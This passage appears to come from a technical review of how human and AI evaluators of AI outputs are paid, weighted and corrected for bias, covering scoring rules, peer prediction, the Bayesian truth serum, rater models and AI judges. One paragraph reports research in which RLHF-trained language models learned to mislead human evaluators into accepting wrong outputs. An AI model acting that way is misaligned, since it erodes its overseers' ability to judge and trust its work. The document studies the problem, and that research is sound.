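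Suppose an evaluator believes that a program has a 0.7 chance of passing a hidden test. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming to be certain that the program will pass gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30.

A linear payment may sound fairer. The developer could pay evaluators a dollar times the probability they gave to what actually happened. But then this evaluator would earn the most by exaggerating:

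| Reported probability | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | $0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | $0.66 |
| 1 | 0.30 | $0.70 |

For any belief *b* and report *r*, the expected Brier loss is

(r − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first part is zero only when the report matches the belief. The second comes from the evaluator's uncertainty, and only learning more about the program can reduce it.

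Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the guarantee holds only for people who care about their average pay and not about risk. Reporting 0.5 always brings a penalty of 0.25, while reporting 0.7 brings a penalty of either 0.09 or 0.49, so a cautious evaluator might choose 0.5. Contests can have the opposite effect, because someone who needs to finish near the top may gamble on extreme answers. Beck and colleagues used a contest of this kind when they offered a bonus to the most accurate 10%, and the bonus did not improve the checking of AI figures.

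A proper scoring rule rewards honesty even if each answer has only a small chance of being checked, so the developer could have specialists examine one judgment in 20. The developer could also mix in items with known answers, as *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes for people who compare AI answers. This works only if evaluators can't recognize those items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) also studies how to pay these evaluators, but its numerical experiments take preference probabilities from reward models, so they don't show how people would respond to the payments.

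### Paying people when nobody can check the answer

Many judgments of AI can't be checked against a known correct answer. The simplest alternative is to pay people when they agree, but this discourages them from reporting anything that others are likely to miss. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx in a picture does better by writing "lynx", because others are more likely to give that answer. An evaluator who finds a subtle security flaw would lose money by reporting it. Developers create the same incentive when they keep only evaluators who agree with the majority.

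Scoring people against a better benchmark can make their answers more accurate. Lehmann describes a study by Karger and colleagues (2021), in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts. The researchers told one group that they would earn the most by predicting the answers of a separate team of proven forecasters. This group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive for accuracy. A developer could try scoring evaluators against a hidden panel of specialists, although that would also reward them for predicting the specialists' mistakes.

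*Peer prediction*, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses what each person's answer implies about other people's answers. Suppose half of all programs have a bug, and evaluators see a bug in 80% of the faulty programs and think they see one in 20% of the sound ones. Someone who sees a bug should expect a 68% chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) that a colleague will see one too. Someone who sees none should expect a 32% chance. The payment system treats a report of "bug" as a 68% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will report a bug, and "no bug" as a 32% forecast, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

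| What people do | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 0.22 |
| One person lies while the others are honest | 0.35 |
| Everyone always says "no bug" | 0.10 |

Honesty is an *equilibrium* here, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But everyone always saying "no bug" is also an equilibrium, and it pays better. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes punishing groups whose answers are all the same.

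The developer also has to know the 68% and 32% figures, and evaluators have to share the beliefs behind them. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that the method also fails if one person's impression doesn't help predict another's. If people's tastes in metaphors were unrelated, for example, the developer would have nothing to base the payments on.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction, which pays people based on how their reports compare with other people's. In *Trick or Treat*, they describe an online game in which more than 3,000 players each secretly received one of two kinds of candy and claimed to have one or the other. Under one payment rule, honest players would earn $0.91 on average, but players who all named the same candy would earn $1.20 or $1.50. When coordination paid better than honesty, most players coordinated on answers that revealed nothing. When the researchers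 made those answers unattractive, players stopped coordinating but still didn't become truthful. Without peer prediction, most players were consistently honest.

Coordination was easy in the game because the same few players met for 20 or 30 rounds, saw a summary of earlier claims, and had learned from the instructions that a false claim was acceptable. Evaluators usually work alone, but they could still settle on "no" for every question about rare harms without communicating.

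Newer methods address some of these problems. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) develops payments for pairwise comparisons under which, if everyone uses the same strategy, honesty pays best, though reversing every answer can pay equally well. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, look for payments that also work for people who don't value every extra point equally, such as those who need a certain score to earn a bonus, and they have a method for questions with two possible answers. However, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, show that most of the expected equilibria fail when people have graded impressions but must choose one of two answers, as many evaluators who compare AI answers must.

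### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) doesn't require the developer to know how people's opinions are related. Each person answers a question and predicts what percentage of people will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

If 30% of people call a chatbot's reply condescending and the average predicted share (a geometric mean) is 20%, those people each score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. If the other 70% all give an answer with an average predicted share of 80%, they each score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. A second score rewards people for predicting the shares accurately.

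The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose evaluators who find the reply condescending expect 40% of people to agree with them, while the rest expect only 15% to find it condescending. If both groups know this about each other, they can work out which answer should score best:

| Evaluator's real opinion | Expected score for "condescending" | Expected score for "not condescending" |
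|---|---|---|
| Condescending | 0.59 | −0.21 |
| Not condescending | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Each group expects the honest answer to score higher, including the one that believes it is in the minority.

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, updates them correctly, and answers honestly if others do. It also assumes a group so large that one person's answer doesn't affect the totals. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, doubt that real surveys meet these conditions and acknowledge that honest answering is not the only equilibrium. They therefore tested the method on people who had a reason to exaggerate.

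In the first two experiments, people said which brands, scientific terms and other items they recognized. The researchers had invented a third of the items. In the second experiment, the truth serum reduced claims to recognize invented items from 24% to 13%, while claims about real items fell only from 58% to 54%. When people earned 25 cents for every item they claimed to know, they claimed 55% of the invented items without the truth serum and 16% with it. Another 27 people, who were paid based on the scores but not told how the payments worked, also claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

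Two later tests were less encouraging. Both were registered reports, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data. *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary payment on seven opinion questions. It also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes how people answer themselves. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) expected the truth serum to make people admit to more socially undesirable views, such as that some groups are inferior.

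| Test | People | Result with the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec, first experiment | 133 | Claims about invented items fell from 20% to 14% |
| Weaver and Prelec, second experiment | 117 | Claims about invented items fell from 24% to 13% |
| Schoenegger and Verheyen | 700 planned | No significant difference |
| Neville and Williams | 877 | Undesirable views fell by 0.36 standard deviations |

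Weaver and Prelec measure honesty better, because any claim to recognize something that doesn't exist must be false. Neville and Williams had to assume which answers people would be ashamed of, and admit they may have misjudged some. They also paid the same bonus to everyone in the top half, so their participants had less reason to maximize their average score than the theory assumes. Still, the truth serum is meant for opinion questions without a right answer, and it did not clearly help with those. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for questions whose answers nobody can check, and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because people don't understand how they work.

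Even when the truth serum works, it only gets people to report what they believe. In Weaver and Prelec's second experiment, 54% of people paid according to the truth serum still claimed to know "interjunction", an invented language term, probably because it resembles "interjection". If most evaluators honestly believe a chatbot's false claim about a television, the truth serum can reward them for calling it true.

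AI researchers have begun to use these methods, but with AI models as the respondents. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It identifies the assumption of shared beliefs as the biggest practical barrier, and proves that the method can work without this assumption if the pool of participants is large and varied enough. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to discourage flattery, applying it to groups of 64 AI-generated answers. There seems to be no published experiment that uses either method to pay people for judging AI outputs.

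### Should confident evaluators count for more?

Once evaluators have stated their confidence, a developer could give more weight to confident judgments. Suppose two evaluators are each 60% sure that a plan is safe, and a third is 95% sure that it isn't. If the evaluators are right as often as they say, make independent mistakes and start from even odds, the developer can weight each verdict by ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the stated confidence. The two approvals add up to 0.81 and the objection counts for 2.94, so the developer should conclude that the plan is probably unsafe.

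But the third evaluator may say 95% about everything and be right only 65% of the time. The correct weight would then be 0.62, and the two hesitant approvals should win. Weighting votes by raw confidence favors people who sound sure, so the developer first has to test evaluators on items with known answers and adjust their confidence to match their record.

UK AISI lists as an open question whether using people's confidence to weight their judgments leads to better-aligned models. It distinguishes between giving less weight to a person's less confident choices and giving less weight to people whose confidence is a poor guide. The first option avoids comparing bold people with modest ones, and some evidence supports it. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people judged which of two stories was more similar to a third. When an AI judge was fully confident, it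 agreed with 97.0% of people's most confident choices, but only about two-thirds of their least confident ones. However, people and the AI may simply have been confident about the same easy cases.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that hasty generalizations often misled people, but that people were less confident about them than about some fallacies they rated as less logical. Low confidence was therefore a partial warning of error, at least when comparing types of fallacy. Confidence also seems useful for selecting AI labels. For one pair of models in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), training on the 30% of labels that a small model was most confident about gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all its labels and 65.7% for human labels. This doesn't show that people's stated confidence would be as useful.

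*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al.) proposes weighting people by how consistently they answer, which doesn't depend on how sure they claim to be. But someone who always prefers the longer answer would get full weight. On questions of value, weighting by either consistency or confidence also gives some people a larger vote. That is hard to justify when evaluators are supposed to represent a divided public, because being unsure doesn't make someone's interests less important.

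Weighting by confidence also can't correct a mistake that evaluators are sure about. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged AI answers and programs and stated their confidence, which the researchers converted into a yes or no at a 50% cutoff. After RLHF, evaluators made more mistakes and accepted wrong outputs more often, even though they could run the programs on their own test cases. Their stated confidence could have warned the developer if they were hesitant when they accepted a wrong output, but if the model had fully convinced them, weighting would have given their mistakes more influence.

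## How can format effects be measured and corrected?

Suppose a form makes people rate a chatbot's answers 5 points too high on a 100-point scale. Hiring more evaluators reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of an error that everyone shares. *Mean squared error*, the average squared distance between an estimate and the right value, shows the two parts separately:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / number of evaluators

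The bias here is the 5 points that the form adds to the average answer. The variance is the square of the spread (standard deviation) of individual answers, so a spread of 20 points gives a variance of 400.

| Evaluators | Mean squared error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the right value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 + 100 = 125 | 92% |
| 100 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 25 + 0.4 = 25.4 | Almost zero |

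The error never falls below 25, however many people answer. As the group grows, the 95% interval, the margin of error that researchers usually report, narrows around the wrong number. A large study that uses one format can therefore be more misleading than a small one, because its result looks more precise.

### What each test can detect

| Test | What the developer does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
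|---|---|---|---|
| Split-ballot experiment | Randomly assigns people different versions of a question | A difference between the versions' averages | Which version is right |
| Repeated items | Asks the same question again after a delay | Guessing and lapses of attention | Any bias that is the same both times |
| Reworded items | Asks an equivalent question in other words | Answers that depend on the wording | Any bias the two wordings share |
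| Swapped order | Shows the same pair of answers in both orders | A preference for one position | Errors unrelated to position |
| Known answers | Mixes in items that specialists have already settled | Mistakes, including consistent ones | Problems with questions of opinion |
| Interviews | Asks people how they understood the question | Different readings of words like "helpful" | Influences people don't notice |

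Ghafouri and colleagues link the tests to particular problems, using repeated items to detect non-attitudes, for example, and reworded items to detect constructed preferences. In practice the results overlap, because someone who guesses will also change answers when the wording changes. A rewording test therefore needs a comparison group that sees the original wording twice. If 20% of people change their verdict on the same question and 30% change it on the reworded one, the new wording explains only the extra 10 percentage points.

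Repeating a question also separates lasting differences between people from momentary lapses. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people checking factual claims. One marks a true claim about vitamin D as true, the other marks it as false, and both give the same answers when asked again. Both correctly mark another claim, that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, as true at first, but one of them marks it as false the second time. A developer who saw only the first answers about vitamin D and the second answers about Venus would see one right and one wrong answer for each claim. Training might help the person who doesn't know about vitamin D, while the person who slipped on Venus may just need a break.

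Of the tests in the table, only comparison with known answers directly checks whether a verdict is right, but only some questions have known answers. Interviews are useful for the rest. An interviewer could ask an evaluator what "helpful" meant in each of their last three verdicts. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey organizations may spend weeks or months drafting questions and testing them in interviews. They then try the survey on a small group to see how long people take and how often they answer "don't know". But interviews won't reveal every influence. Visitors to the French chatbot site explained their votes by the content of the answers, when the speed of the display had also affected their votes.

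### How many people a split-ballot experiment needs

If each person gives one rating, the usual formula is

people per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × spread² / difference²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. To detect a 5-point difference with a spread of 20, a developer needs 2 × 7.84 × 400 / 25, or about 250 people per version. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many. With nine people per version, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

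Having each person rate more items has limited benefit because it doesn't average out lasting differences between people, such as how harshly they rate. Suppose these differences account for half of the variance of 400, and the other half varies from item to item. If everyone rates the same 20 items, the variance of a person's average is 200 + 200/20 = 210, and the experiment still needs about 132 people per version. With a thousand items each, it would need about 125.

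Giving everyone both versions requires far fewer people, because each person's harshness cancels out. If people rate ten items in one version and ten in the other, with the two sets of items switched for half the people, 13 people would be enough in theory. That figure assumes that the form affects everyone equally and that using one version doesn't influence answers in the next, which is doubtful. For instance, participants who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept rejecting unfair offers after the instructions changed. A developer can randomize which version comes first and check whether the result also appears in the first half of the session, though that check needs the larger sample.

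### Why stability isn't enough

An evaluator who always picks the longer answer, as in the earlier coding example, can pass every consistency test in the table. Test pairs with known correct answers can expose this habit, but only if the developer chooses the pairs with it in mind. If the longer answer is correct in 80% of the pairs, the evaluator scores 80% and looks competent, but the score falls to 50% if the longer answer is correct in only half of them.

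Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar problem in AI models that judge other models' answers. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect. But when it saw pairs of answers in both orders, the share of its verdicts for one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Its chance-corrected accuracy on a set of questions with objectively correct answers was the third lowest of the 21. The high reliability was also partly a result of running the judges with a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output.

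Length bias was tiny in all 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. But the researchers tested only one form of the question, and they warn against assuming that the bias has gone away in general.

Agreement with people can also look better than it is. The best AI judges matched human verdicts about 85% of the time on one set of chatbot answers, but scored only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to lucky matches. But if a judge choosing among three options would match people a third of the time by chance, 85% agreement would still score about 0.77, so luck can't explain the whole gap. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, since the 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called equal and the corrected score apparently includes them. The 85% figure therefore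 doesn't penalize a judge for never declaring a tie. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that researchers have studied the repeatability of AI judges extensively, but have paid much less attention to whether the judges measure the intended quality.

### Correcting comparisons for each evaluator

Statistical models can remove some biases after the fact. For pairwise comparisons, a developer can add terms for each evaluator to the Bradley–Terry formula:

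P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s × (r_first − r_second) + b)))

Here *b* is still the evaluator's preference for the first position, and *s* is their *sensitivity*, meaning how strongly a difference in quality affects their choices. Someone who guesses has a sensitivity of zero. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a similar reliability term for each human evaluator, so that careless people have less influence on the result.

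*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating an AI judge's sensitivity without accounting for position bias can be a serious mistake. Suppose an evaluator has a sensitivity of 1 but picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. If answer A is one point better than B, this evaluator chooses A 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% of the time when it comes second. The average is about 60%, which the ordinary formula converts to a lead of 0.39 instead of 1. The evaluator seems much less able to tell good answers from bad ones than it is, even though the developer balanced the order perfectly. In the earlier example of order effects, randomizing the positions came close to the real lead only because the position bias was small.

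A developer who drops the least sensitive judges could therefore drop the wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues included position, the set of three least sensitive judges changed on three of four datasets. On one dataset, the top-ranked chatbot changed from claude-v1 to GPT-4, matching human votes. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) argued for correcting human workers' position bias instead of discarding the workers, because some are biased only when tired or confused.

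Position bias is easy to correct because position has nothing to do with quality and the developer can randomize it. Length bias is harder to correct because longer answers may win by being more complete. *OSCAR* includes a length term too, but a correction that treats every advantage of length as bias would then penalize good answers. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, the developer needs pairs that differ in length but not in quality, such as an answer and a padded copy of it.

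### Correcting ratings for harsh and lenient evaluators

For ratings, the main correction comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in how harshly they grade. A *many-facet Rasch model* assumes that a score depends on the quality of the work, the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, the evaluator's severity, and how hard it is to reach each point on the scale:

ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − step k

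Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and the step are both 0. An evaluator choosing between a 5 and a 6 would give the 6 about 88% of the time if their severity is −1, and 50% of the time if their severity is 1. The model estimates all these numbers together and gives a quality estimate with the severity removed. Like ordinal regression, it doesn't assume that the points on the scale are evenly spaced.

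Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a statistical model to 6,312 news-summary ratings published by OpenAI. Fifteen people had scored summaries by 17 AI model versions and by human writers, as well as the first three sentences of each article. T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback outranked both T5 and the human writers. The researchers conclude that some models had received higher raw scores because their evaluators were lenient.

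This explanation is doubtful because most evaluators had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A harsh evaluator would have lowered every average by a similar amount, leaving the ranking mostly unchanged. The researchers fitted the model separately for each source of summaries because a joint version didn't work. Separate fits don't necessarily share a zero point, so the new ranking could partly reflect differences between their zero points. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

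The method also needs evaluators whose work overlaps. If one person scores only model X and another scores only model Y, a difference in scores could come from the models or from the evaluators' severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that severity may not be constant. An evaluator might be harsh only about political answers, or become harsher during the day.

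The model measures each evaluator's severity only relative to the others. If a form makes everyone 5 points more generous, nobody stands out, and the model attributes the 5 points to better answers. To detect the effect, the developer has to collect ratings in two formats and estimate severity separately in each.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured the effect of question order on nine AI models. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, ranging from how respectful the comment was to whether it called for genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful option. The largest change would lower a 50% chance of choosing that option to about 35%.

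Their model also showed that the scales for the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide did not work properly. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but the estimated steps were out of order. Agreement between the models was still high on most questions, including the one about violence, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have missed the problem.

### Shared examples

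*Anchoring vignettes* (unrelated to anchoring bias) are another way to handle differences in how people use a scale. Survey researchers have everyone rate the same few short examples, then interpret each person's other answers relative to those ratings. For AI outputs, the examples could be one answer with a dangerous mistake and one with a trivial mistake.

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
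| Dangerous mistake | 2 | 1 |
| Trivial mistake | 5 | 3 |
| New answer | 4 | 4 |
| Where the new answer falls | Between the examples | Better than both |

Both evaluators gave the new answer a 4, but they disagree about it. If evaluator 2 had given it a 2, their opinions would have been similar despite the different raw scores.

The method assumes that people apply the same standard to the examples as to everything else they rate. This assumption can fail in surveys, where people rate strangers in the examples and then themselves. It seems safer for AI evaluation, where the examples and the real items are both AI outputs. The method also assumes that people see the examples in the same way. This assumption fails if someone considers the trivial mistake worse than the dangerous one, but the developer can at least see that in the ratings.

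Vignettes work better than severity models when a form makes all raters more generous, because the examples' scores rise too and the new answer's position relative to them doesn't change. But vignettes won't correct a form that raises the scores of particular outputs, such as long ones, more than others, unless the examples also vary in length.

The benefit of vignettes also depends on how much people differ in their use of a scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most survey respondents treat the steps on a scale as evenly spaced or nearly so. It did not study harshness, so vignettes could still be useful for evaluators who space their scores evenly but differ in how harshly they score.

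### Averaging over several formats

Kern and colleagues recommended using several versions of a labeling screen, and the error formula shows why this can work. Suppose each possible format has its own bias, typically about 5 points, and that the biases are as likely to be positive as negative. With 100 evaluators divided equally among five formats, the expected error is

5²/5 + 400/100 = 5 + 4 = 9

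With a single format, it would be 29. The developer pays for the same number of judgments and only has to build more forms.

The case for averaging assumes that the formats' biases are unrelated, but they may not be. Five forms that all show two answers side by side, for example, will share whatever bias that layout causes. If 3 points of bias are common to every format and only the rest varies, the expected error is 3² + 4²/5 + 4, or about 16. Averaging can also increase the error if the developer already has good evidence that one format is more accurate than the others.

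*Measuring the Machine* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to AI models, replacing each question with 6 to 20 paraphrases. For example, "How important is family in your life?" also appeared as "How much does family matter in your life?" Even capitalizing "God" or changing the spelling of "organization" sometimes altered the answers. Combining the answers across paraphrases gave more stable results. Spelling probably doesn't affect how people answer, but larger changes in wording may well do so.

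### What a single format hides

Some questions cannot be answered statistically if all the judgments came from one format. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two common cases.

One case is when the answers always appear in the same order. In the earlier example, answer A appeared to lead by 0.85 points when it came first. With only those votes, the developer couldn't tell whether A was 0.85 points better with no position bias, or no better than B with a position bias of 0.85. Every combination that adds up to 0.85 predicts the same votes, so more votes wouldn't help unless some were collected with B first.

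The other case is a form without a tie button. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B.

| What people really think | Prefer A | See no difference | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Half see no difference, and 60% of them click A | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Most see no difference, and two-thirds of them click A | 20% | 60% | 20% |

All three groups would produce the same 60–40 result, but in the last one, A's lead would come entirely from how undecided people click.

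The same reasoning applies to wording, layout and timing. If everyone saw the same form, the data can't separate the quality of the answers from the effect of the form. The ratings would be the same if every answer were 5 points better and the form's effect were 5 points lower. Chew and colleagues split labeling errors into parts that come from the item, the person and the occasion, but they leave the effects of task format to future research. In data from a single form, a format effect would be counted in those other parts.

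Comparisons between models are still valid if a bias raises every score equally, but not if it favors one model's style. In either case, the developer can keep the old data but needs new judgments of a random sample of the same items in another format. If the new format gives scores 5 points lower, the developer can convert the old scores to the new scale. Deciding which scale is closer to the truth still requires known answers or other outside evidence.

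### Would AI judges solve the problem?

The test of AI labels mentioned earlier, which Reiter and colleagues published in September 2026, shows why repeatability is a poor reason to replace human evaluators with AI judges. AI judges are cheap and don't get tired or bored, but using them would not by itself solve the problem of unstable judgments.

The seven models labeled Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions combined three choices (a 3 × 2 × 2 design):

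- The model gave both labels together with offensive language first, gave both with hate speech first, or answered two separate requests.
- It saw one tweet at a time or six at once.
- It gave only the labels, or added its confidence in each.

The definitions stayed the same throughout. Each model labeled the tweets three times with each version, which produced 755,999 labels for each of the two questions. The median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version, 0.76 between versions, and 0.54 with the majority of human evaluators. Across combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

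The researchers then calculated the uncertainty in the estimated share of offensive or hateful tweets as they accounted for more sources of variation. The table gives the 95% margin of error in percentage points.

| Sources of variation included | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Which tweets happened to be in the sample | ±1.5 | ±1.7 |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 | ±1.8 |
| Also the version of the task | ±11.1 | ±11.4 |
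| Also the choice of model | ±12.8 | ±17.7 |

A developer who only repeated one version of the labeling task would report a margin of error of about 1.6 points for offensive language and miss most of the uncertainty. There is also no standard correction, since showing six tweets at once raised the share of hate speech labels in three models and lowered it in four.

One weak model inflates some of these figures. When Llama 3.1 8B saw six tweets at once, its share of offensive labels fell by 20 points, compared with 6 points or less for every other model. Its labels also often changed between runs. GPT-5.4 was much steadier, with an average agreement of 0.93 between runs and 0.84 between versions. The study didn't include Claude or Gemini models, and it used tweets rather than AI outputs. It also kept the wording fixed, though wording is one of the most obvious ways two developers' instructions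 might differ.

Reiter and colleagues conclude that a model's stated confidence can't replace a comparison of different versions, but their results suggest it could help a developer choose which items to send to people. Given one tweet whose label changed between versions and one whose label didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first roughly 93% of the time. However, confidence doesn't show whether a different version would raise or lower the overall share. It also depends on the format. Models were on average 6.6 points less confident about their offensive-language labels when they saw the same tweets in groups of six.

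AI judges make format tests affordable. Labeling all 3,000 tweets three times, one tweet at a time, cost about $12 with GPT-5.4. A developer who plans to use an AI judge can test a dozen formats before choosing one. The same tests would be expensive with people. The results apply only to that AI judge, since the same change can affect people in the opposite way.

Replacing people with AI can also change the standard being applied. When Sachdeva and Boudol placed their nine models on a scale based on human ratings, all nine were more inclined than the median person to label comments as hateful. Averaging the models' ratings would not remove that difference, just as hiring more people doesn't correct a biased form.
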